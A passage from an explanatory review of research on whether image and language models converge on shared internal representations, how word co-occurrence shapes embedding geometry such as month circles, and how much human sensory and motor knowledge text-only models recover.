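Two studies from November 2026 defend parts of the hypothesis. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that Wikipedia's captions, which are short and often say little about the picture, had hidden the trend among newer models. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 on several sets of captions. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also aligned better with the image model, with a correlation of 0.66 on careful human-written descriptions and 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful descriptions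 to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Ability in school mathematics was not reliably linked to alignment.

With good captions, agreement between image and language models exceeded 0.3, about twice the best score of 2024. Pairs of models trained on the same medium reached about 0.5. The trend reappears in these results, but they don't resolve the objection about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

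In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then tested whether one model's set of directions matches another's after a rotation, which turns the whole set without stretching it and so preserves every angle. Across families of language models, a rotation carried over 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best linear map, even though a linear map can also stretch the space.

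They tested the match by fitting a rotation from a language model's vectors to those of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They fitted it on 1,446 words, which did not include test words such as "dog" and "elephant". They then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the language model, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's vectors for one half of a picture showing two dogs. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across many pairs of objects, it named the new object only in the altered half in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 0.05 per cent without the intervention.

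Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions transferred both ways between every classifier and language model tested, but with only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the effect on a classifier also raised the scores of closely related categories, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement is coarse. The classifiers had also learned to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen and named. DINO models, which learn from photographs without such categories, did not align with language models in this way, although their ordinary representations do.

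*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) studies models that learn to give paired inputs similar vectors. Its theorem predicts that, under ideal conditions, separately trained image and text models will arrive at the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation, if each pair consists of two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. An ordinary language model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, so its training also favors encoding details of wording that no photograph shows. On the 2024 benchmark, a small text model that learned from pairs of descriptions scored 0.184, while a language model 660 times larger scored 0.154.

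The experiment is more convincing than the theorem's application to it. The theorem assumes that each observation reveals the complete state of the scene, but a caption reveals only part of it, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, identifies a problem even when the assumption holds. If both observations reveal exactly the same state, any way of encoding that state gives them identical vectors, so training does not favor one arrangement over another, and two models could both succeed yet disagree completely.

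### Untrained networks

If training brings models closer to reality, trained models should resemble one another more than untrained ones do. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite. They gave 800 questions in mathematics, science and common sense to 14 language models and to untrained versions of the same models, with random weights. On CKA, which measures how similar models' internal representations are, the untrained versions scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. On a measure based on five nearest neighbours, the scores were 0.592 and 0.435.

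Inflated CKA scores can't explain the neighbour result, because chance would give less than 0.01. Shuffling the questions wouldn't expose the problem, because untrained models of similar design still receive the same text and may turn similar wording into similar vectors. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own way of working. They also found that, except in mathematics, the trained models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong than on questions most got right, which is the opposite of what a shared grasp of reality should produce.

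The study therefore shows that a high similarity score alone does not establish that two systems share a model of the world. This objection is weaker for comparisons of images with text, which Usama and Chang did not test. Untrained language and image models receive entirely different inputs, so a common design is less likely to make them look similar. When Murphy and Brostow randomised the layers of their image classifiers, the steering effect of directions from language models fell by a factor of 3.5, so most but not all of the effect depended on what the classifiers had learned.

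### The world or human interests

Even perfect agreement between two models would not show what their shared representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds to make this point about models. If a mental state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarly, a vector that image and language models share might stand for dogs, or for the things people photograph and call dogs.

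People decide what to photograph, which pictures to publish and what to mention in a caption, so the data reflect human interests as well as the world. An image model and a language model could both treat dogs as a category because dogs resemble one another, or because people take an interest in dogs, and both explanations predict the same alignment score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that models of text agree more about common words than about rare ones, and attributes this to the larger number of examples, which reduces noise. But the number of examples depends on what people like to write about.

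Zhang, Shao and colleagues go further in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), proposing that models of images and three-dimensional shapes converge on the structure of language. Their evidence is a version of the neighbour test that can give different scores in its two directions. For images and language the scores were 0.577 and 0.566, a small gap that favoured language in 83 per cent of model pairs. But their own simulations show that such a gap can arise just because one model's vectors are packed more tightly. The result doesn't show that image models move towards language as they improve.

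Colour is a clearer case, because researchers can check it against physics. Huh and colleagues offer it as an example of convergence. They derived one arrangement of colours from photographs and another from text, and both roughly matched human colour perception. But the circle of hues comes from human eyes. Ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because those three are enough to reproduce colour for an eye with three types of colour receptor. Photographs and text therefore converge on a structure that depends partly on the human observer.

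Photographs and captions alone can't show whether models converge on the world or on human interests, because people choose what to photograph and describe. Records that people did not select or design for their own senses, such as ultraviolet photographs taken at random, would be a better test. If language models matched such records on distinctions that people seldom mention, that would be real support for the view that models converge on the world. The existing evidence slightly favors convergence on human interests, since image and language models agree best on the categories that people name.

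## The view that model geometry reflects which words occur together

According to the co-occurrence view, the geometry of a model's internal vectors follows from how often words appear near each other in its training text. This would explain how the text's contents become an arrangement of vectors, whether the text reflects people's outlook or the world itself.

The best-studied examples concern time. Modell and colleagues found that OpenAI's embeddings of the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" lie roughly on a loop. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order (a rank correlation above 0.99). *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from word counts.

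### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with older word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from which words appear near which. Karkada and colleagues count two words as occurring together if they are at most 16 words apart, and give closer pairs more weight. For each pair of words i and j, they then calculate

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. If a pair occurs together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, its entry in the table is (1.5 − 1)/(½ × 2.5) = 0.4. The entry is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative for pairs that occur together less often.

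The entry is close to an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log[P_ij/(P_i P_j)], the logarithm in Huh and colleagues' formula. For the same pair, PMI is log 1.5, or 0.405. The two measures differ most for words that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity and M is −2. Because M stays finite, it is easier to approximate with vectors.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce the whole PMI table if its vectors had enough dimensions. In practice they have far too few, so the model can't reproduce all of it. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) simplified word2vec's training objective until they could solve it exactly. They proved that the simplified model learns the strongest patterns in M, one after another, until it has learned as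 many as its vectors have dimensions. The proof requires a particular weighting of common and rare words, but on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia the simplified model learned much as word2vec does and produced similar vectors.

A "pattern" here is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor by which the list grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, which measures the pattern's strength. Each pattern supplies one coordinate of every word's vector. Once the pattern is scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate is its number in the pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue.

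### Four seasons on a circle

Adjusted for how common each word is, "January" and "February" occur together about as often as "November" and "December". Karkada and colleagues assume that this adjusted rate depends only on the interval between any two months. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month one place along the calendar leaves the rates unchanged.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

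| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn. Multiplying the spring row by it gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the summer row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the autumn and winter rows give −0.9 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.9, so 0.9 is its eigenvalue. The table has four such patterns:

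| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same coordinate, so researchers remove it by subtracting the average vector before plotting. The two strongest remaining patterns, both with eigenvalue 0.9, place spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order. If the two eigenvalues differed, they would lie on an ellipse.

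The calendar order depends on neighbouring seasons occurring together more often than opposite ones. If the 0.4s and 0.1s changed places, (1, −1, 1, −1) would become the strongest remaining pattern, with an eigenvalue of 1.2 against 0.6 for the pair. The main division would then separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine wave and a sine wave, each sampled at four points in the year. Waves appear for any number of evenly spaced items on a cycle. If a shift leaves the table unchanged, shifting a pattern must produce another pattern of equal strength, and a shifted cosine wave is just a mixture of a cosine and a sine. With twelve months, numbered m = 0 to 11, the circle is

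(r cos(2πm/12), r sin(2πm/12))

where the radius r depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. Weaker patterns contain faster waves. In the example, (1, −1, 1, −1) raises spring and autumn by 0.27 in a third dimension and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months form the same shape in real models, and researchers call it a "Pringle" after the crisp.

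Unlike months, the years from 1700 to 2020 do not form a loop. Their patterns are still waves, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The two strongest waves trace an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples to it. A simple probe can read a date from the vectors because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line that rises with the year. Each additional wave improves the approximation.

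### Months and years in real text

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on vectors for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, based on 2.72 billion tokens. How often months occurred together did depend mainly on the interval between them, and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. As predicted, the months lay on a circle and the years on an open curve. Both shapes also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, when the researchers gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The theory predicted the relative strengths of the waves better than their absolute size, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has many.

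Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test with the names of the months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The interval between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels. They also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry and applied it to 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Counting which chords occur close together was enough to recover the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys are related, so the mechanism isn't specific to words.

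*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also found the circle in a different kind of network, one trained to compress a list of the words in a passage and then restore it. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" beside the months they occur with. This saves space because "December" helps the network restore "Christmas". When the researchers gave the network more room, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles and the circle faded, so co-occurrence shapes these vectors only when the network has to compress.

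Similar theories cover relationships unrelated to time. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen from co-occurrence, using yes-or-no attributes such as male or female instead of a position on a line or circle. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied categories within categories, such as birds within animals. Words that are closer in WordNet, a database of such relationships, tend to occur together more often. Given this, their theory predicts that the strongest patterns separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec-style embeddings and in the vectors that a Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens. A model's vectors can therefore form a taxonomy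 without any special mechanism for classifying things.

Some departures from the theory come from how text encodes words. "May" is off the circle in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma showed the same distortion when the prompt was just the name of the month, but with the longer prompt the distortion faded from layer to layer. Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, so it gives similar vectors to years a century apart, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935.

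### Deleting the evidence for the circle

To test whether the circle came only from passages that mention two months together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. (They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited only the table.) In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. May was again an exception, and they left it out when fitting the circle. The similarities between the months' vectors were also close to the original values of the erased entries.

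The circle survives because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four seasonal words have these similarities with three of the seasons:

| | Ski | Blossom | Beach | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Spring | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

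Multiplying the winter and spring rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.48. The same calculation for winter and summer gives 0.18. So winter is closer to spring than to summer, even if no sentence mentions two seasons.

Karkada and colleagues express this with a hidden variable, the time of year. Each word has a peak season and becomes less common away from it. If the season is the only thing linking two words, their co-occurrence depends only on how far apart their peaks are, and this symmetry produces the circle. The pattern's eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so a large vocabulary makes the seasonal pattern very strong. The edit changed at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries, far too few to disturb that pattern. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the edited entries exactly, but shorter vectors capture only the strong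 patterns, which fill in what the edit removed.

To check this explanation, the researchers built a small table from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. The months returned to their correct order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which don't vary with the season, the order did not return.

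The same redundancy probably makes stereotypes hard to remove by deleting sentences. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues, who deleted every sentence containing a pair of words from an analogy, such as "king" and "queen", and found that embeddings trained on the remaining text could still complete the analogy. If a developer removed every sentence linking nurses with women, a model could presumably still learn the association, since many other words vary with gender. This supports Resnik's argument that a model can learn an assumption without reading a sentence that states it.

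### From word embeddings to deep models

These proofs cover only word embeddings, while a large language model also learns from word order and longer passages. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theorems to such a model's internal representations depends on an empirical assumption.

*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) studies prompts such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" It assumes that changing the day in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the answers by the same number of days. Under this assumption, it proves that the best possible vectors in a simplified model of next-token training have the same symmetry, so the similarity between the vectors for two days depends only on the interval between the days. But the simplified model lets the final vectors take any value, so it leaves out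 the layers that compute them.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to memorise which items in an artificial network were directly linked. The transformers arranged the items so that their vectors reflected distances across the whole network, even between items that had never appeared together in training, although they could have stored each link separately, as in a lookup table. In a simple two-layer model, the researchers traced this arrangement to a tendency to learn the strongest patterns first, much as in the theory of word embeddings. They could not explain the arrangement in deep models, where neither the training task nor a shortage of storage space accounts for it.

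A circle can also arise without information from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. No pair of numbers appeared more than once in their data, so co-occurrence carried no information about which numbers were close. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because circles are useful for this kind of addition. Finding a circle in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the circle came from word counts.

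Finding a circle in a model's representations also does not show how the model reasons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle on which it represents months. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. The researchers could reliably read the circle for the answer only several layers after the addition.

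### The hidden variable

The co-occurrence theory explains how structure gets from text into vectors, but it takes the word counts as given. In the equations, the hidden variable is just a position on a line or a circle. It could come from the world, the human body or a convention.

The months show how hard it can be to separate natural facts from human conventions. The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, but people chose to divide the year into twelve named months. The seven-day week is a convention, and Engels and colleagues (2025) found that weekdays also form a ring in language models. The circle of hues depends on human eyes. If word co-occurrence produces all these circles in the same way, the geometry alone can't show which of them correspond to something outside human life.

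Supporters of the inheritance and convergence views can both accept the theory. In Huh and colleagues' simplified world, each event gets one sentence, so word counts are a fair sample of events. If people instead write a great deal about some events and nothing about others, the same equations give vectors that reflect what people pay attention to.

Years offer a small test because they pass evenly but people write about some more than others. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two World Wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about wartime events. The vectors therefore reflect what people wrote about rather than the even passage of time. Seasonal words may also reflect where writers live. Australians ski in August, so a model that associates "ski" with December has learned the seasons as writers in the Northern Hemisphere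 describe them.

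## How much human sensory experience text-only models recover

The three views make overlapping predictions about the senses. If models inherit the human outlook, they should arrange colours and sounds roughly as people do, and do worst with experiences that people seldom describe. If capable models converge on the world itself, a good text model should come to resemble models that learn from pictures or recordings. If word co-occurrence determines the geometry, the arrangement should be clear for things with common names and less clear for things that people describe in unusual ways. All three views can explain a human-like colour circle, so a model's failures are often more informative than its successes.

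### Similarity ratings in six domains

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found part of the structure of human colour space in the text-only models of the time. Marjieh and colleagues later tested sound, speech and taste as well as colour. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the similarity of two things on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt gave three example pairs with people's ratings, then a new pair, such as the colour codes #FF0000 and #A020F0. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data:

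| Domain | What people compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours of a single wavelength | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

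The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people don't agree closely about consonants either. The agreement between two halves of the human group was 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

For pitch, the models also reproduced a well-known feature of human hearing. Marjieh and colleagues converted each frequency f, in hertz, to a position p on a scale of semitones:

p = 69 + 12 log₂(f/440)

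Doubling a tone's frequency, for example from 440 Hz to 880 Hz, raises it by 12 semitones, or one octave. Western listeners tend to hear tones an octave apart as especially alike. The models' similarity ratings fell as tones moved apart, but jumped back up at exactly 12 semitones. When the researchers plotted GPT-3's ratings, the tones formed a spiral with one turn per octave, a standard picture of how people hear pitch. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel, and its consonant ratings grouped together sounds that speakers form in the same part of the mouth.

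The models could have learned much of this from textbooks. When GPT-4 explained its ratings, it mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons in which one frequency was double the other, and it often described consonants in phonetic terms such as "bilabial" and "fricative". The model still inherits this knowledge from humans, but part of what it inherits is the science of perception.

The notation could also have helped, because colour codes and frequencies are numbers. When the researchers replaced the codes with colour names such as "azure" and "lawn green", GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. It was still 0.53 when they replaced each colour with words that people associated with it. When they shifted the tones by a tenth of a semitone, so that the frequencies no longer matched standard notes, the correlation for pitch was 0.95, slightly higher than before. The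 loudness result remains doubtful, because decibel figures already put the tones in order and a model could do well just by subtracting one from the other.

Training on images as well as text seems not to have helped GPT-4 much. Its advantage over the older models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each). Its ratings of actual colour patches correlated with people's at 0.77, no better than its ratings of colour names, although the prompts with patches lacked the three examples.

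GPT-4 was worse at naming colours than at comparing them. When it chose from a list of 15 names, "turquoise" was its most frequent choice for 46 of 330 standard colour chips, compared with 15 for people. Its naming also got worse when the researchers described the chips in CIE-LAB coordinates instead of colour codes. Marjieh and colleagues attribute this to how often colour codes appear in the training text.

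Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) describes a study of colour metaphors that found a larger difference between people and models. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues asked over 500 men with normal vision, over 150 colour-blind men and GPT-3.5 to match words with a dozen colours. Many of the words, such as "math" and the invented word "gricker", had no obvious colour. People and the model both chose blue for "math", but for "gricker" people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. The two groups of men agreed more with each other than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that even limited experience of colour matters. However, the men also share a culture and a human brain, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that models may never fully approximate human thought.

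### Maps that form and fade across the layers

Ratings show what a model can report, but not how it arranges colours or tones internally. Singh and Chopra examined this in four small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They gave the models short prompts about colours, tones, tastes and emotions, and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. They used the distances between these vectors to draw a two-dimensional map for each layer. They compared each layer with human data by correlating the model's distances with the human ones, and by rotating one map onto the other to measure the fit.

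All four domains produced recognisable maps, but at different depths:

- Taste appeared earliest. The overall map looked right, with mixtures in sensible places, but the distances between particular tastes matched people's less well, and the scores varied erratically from layer to layer.
- Tones formed a smooth arc from low to high in the middle layers, and later layers distorted it.
- Colours formed their ring in the early-middle layers, and in the Qwen model it recovered briefly after its first decline.
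- Emotions spread out by how pleasant and how intense they are, and this map lasted best into the later layers.

The emotion map may last because a person's mood affects so many of the words that could come next. It is also the least sensory of the four maps, since its human data were ratings of emotion words.

The method produces part of the rise in the early layers because it reads only the last token's vector. Every prompt about a tone ended in "Hz", so before the first layer this vector was identical for every tone and could not contain a map of pitch. The last token of a colour code likewise covers only the end of the code, and attention needs at least one layer to bring in the rest. The weak early maps are therefore little evidence of whether the models already had the information at other positions.

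Loyola and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a colour description. Their scores against CIE-LAB peaked in the embedding table or the first few layers, then fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer. Both methods therefore show the later fall in scores, but this one shows little of the earlier rise. This is probably because the embedding for "red" reflects everything the model learned about the word, whereas a model has to assemble a colour code from meaningless pieces.

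Both studies suggest that the maps fade because later layers prepare the next token, which doesn't require keeping similar colours close together. Loyola and colleagues also found that layers matched human colour space better when their vectors spread more evenly over the available dimensions. The correlations between match and spread ranged from about 0.76 to nearly 1. They propose that the last layers compress the vectors and so lose fine distinctions. That is plausible, but two quantities that both decline through the layers will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

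A model can retain colour information even when the map fades. To answer a question about colour, it only needs to select the right next word, and its final vectors can do that without forming a colour wheel. GPT-4's good similarity ratings show that a model's output can closely follow human perception whatever the shape of its last layer.

### Why the two colour studies disagree

Singh and Chopra found a clear colour ring, but Loyola and colleagues found only a weak match to human colour space. The studies differed in almost every respect:

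| | Singh and Chopra | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Colour codes, such as #9B081A | Descriptions, such as "dark green" |
| Vector | Last token | Average of all tokens |
| Human reference | Similarity judgements | CIE-LAB |
| Measure | Rank correlation and fit between maps | CKA |

The prompts are probably the most important difference. A colour code consists of three numbers in base 16, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. In #9B081A these are 155, 8 and 26. The numbers alone are enough to produce a colour wheel. Written in ordinary numbers, six bright colours are:

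- red (255, 0, 0)
- yellow (255, 255, 0)
- green (0, 255, 0)
- cyan (0, 255, 255)
- blue (0, 0, 255)
- magenta (255, 0, 255)

Red is 255 from yellow and magenta, 361 from green and blue, and 442 from cyan. The same pattern holds for each of the other colours, so the six form a ring in hue order. A model that tracked only the three RGB values would reproduce this ring without any information about how the colours look. The notation, like cameras, uses red, green and blue, which suit human eyes, so the model would still take on a human assumption through it.

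The same doubt applies to pitch. A model could produce an arc from low to high just by putting the numbers in order, which language models do anyway. If it treated an octave as a return to the same note, the arc would bend into a spiral like the one in Marjieh and colleagues' data, but Singh and Chopra report an arc. The order of numbers can't explain the maps of taste and emotion, because those prompts used words.

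Loyola and colleagues' descriptions contained no such numbers, and many were vague about the colour. In English, descriptions with a basic colour term such as "red" or "green" reached peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. The co-occurrence view predicts this gap, because "red" appears in far more contexts than "teal" and so gives a model more evidence about how it relates to other words. Fanciful names such as "the swan" identify a colour even less well, and a person who read that name without seeing the colour could not place it exactly either.

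The human references also differ in how hard they are to match. Singh and Chopra took their human colour judgements from Marjieh and colleagues' collection, where the colours are pure spectral ones that differ mainly in hue. CIE-LAB also covers lightness and strength of colour, so a model that orders the hues correctly can still do badly on it.

The match was weak in both models, whichever token was used. When Loyola and colleagues switched to the last token, the peak score fell from 0.20 to 0.03 in one Gemma model but rose from 0.21 to 0.24 in a Llama model.

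A model can score low on the whole arrangement of colours and still encode simpler information about them. A probe on Mistral-7B's sixth layer separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. But the descriptions often contained words such as "red" or "blue", so the probe may have learned little more than which words belong to which group. Loyola and colleagues also report that probes do better in layers that match CIE-LAB more closely, but only 15 of their 120 correlations between match and accuracy were statistically significant, so this link is tentative.

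Agreement between languages was much stronger. In the embedding table, the average similarity between different languages' arrangements of the same colours was 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the model. By the last layer it fell to 0.29 to 0.56. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language shared by many languages, rather than a geometry of colour perception. Some of the agreement in the embedding table may come from spelling, since European languages share words such as "navy" and "turquoise". The conclusion still counts against a simple form of the convergence view, because the languages' arrangements match one another much better than any of them matches the colours.

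GPT-4's similarity ratings were nearly as good for colour names as for colour codes, so the weak match doesn't show that colour words lack the information. A large model can recover much of the colour space from names when a question requires it.

### Sensory and motor features of words

Colours and tones are unusual because people have measured them so thoroughly. Most sensory knowledge concerns ordinary things, such as how a flower smells or which muscles a person uses to kick a ball. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this kind of knowledge with about 4,442 English words. They used two large collections of human ratings covering 18 features:

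- seven that don't name a sense or a movement, such as pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine
- six sensory ones: sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch and sensations inside the body
- five motor ones, for actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rated the same words from nearly the same instructions. The researchers had to change "you" to "human beings" in the questions, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

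For each feature, Xu and colleagues tested whether four models agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features. All six of those sensory and motor results came from GPT-4.

They also compared whole profiles. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance also count. On this test, the OpenAI models matched people almost as well on sensory profiles as on non-sensory ones, but did much worse on motor profiles. The Google models did poorly on both sensory and motor profiles. The decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features therefore holds on average, but not for every model.

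One explanation Xu and colleagues offer for the motor result is that people seldom describe movements. Someone who writes about picking a flower doesn't mention their fingers. This fits the inheritance view, in which models inherit what people leave unsaid as well as what they say. The other explanation is that motor knowledge depends on having a body in a way that knowledge of colour does not. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, because text that leaves out movements would produce the same failure whether or not motor knowledge depends on having a body.

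Xu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's success to learning from images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 was also a stronger model in other ways, and DeepSeek-V3, which processes only text, performed about as well. In later tests on pairs of Qwen3 models, the text-only models' word ratings were closer to people's than those of their counterparts with vision. Learning from images may help with visual features, but these comparisons don't establish that it does.

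Asking a model for a rating is also different from checking what information its word vectors contain. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of 11 sensory and motor features from 378 Mandarin speakers, then used simple regressions to predict those ratings from vectors learned only from text. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average. This is respectable, since the new ratings correlated about as strongly with an earlier set of Chinese ratings for the words they shared. The regressions had an advantage over Xu and colleagues' models because they were fitted to human ratings.

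Sight and hearing were easier to predict than taste and smell. This may be because taste or smell was the strongest feature for only 89 of the 3,000 words, which left the regressions few clear examples to learn from. Disagreement between raters can't explain the difference, because they were at least as consistent about taste and smell as about sight and hearing.

### Rating a feature and using it unprompted

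People usually use what they know about words without rating them, and a model could rate a word's sensory features correctly yet never mention them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared how well 21 models, including the leading ones of early 2026, rate words and use what they know about them.

In the rating test, models rated 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 across 14 features, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. On the five sensory features, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Size made a large difference on these features, with the correlation for Google's Gemma 3 rising from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model)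 to 0.70 with 27 billion.

These results update the findings of Xu and colleagues, which came mainly from 2023 models. Large models now rate sensory features well but are still weak on motor features. The test included only one motor feature, self-motion, on which the same leading models scored between 0.12 and 0.58, and larger models did not consistently score higher. If the convergence view is right, better models should improve on both sensory and motor features, unless text lacks the information about movement.

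The free-production test used 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". For each noun, the model listed four properties or situations that came to mind. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Another model sorted every answer into four categories: things people sense or do, inner states, social situations and verbal associations. Inner states made up 32.5 per cent of people's answers in the original experiment, but 13.5 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Verbal associations made up 26 per cent of people's answers and 44.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

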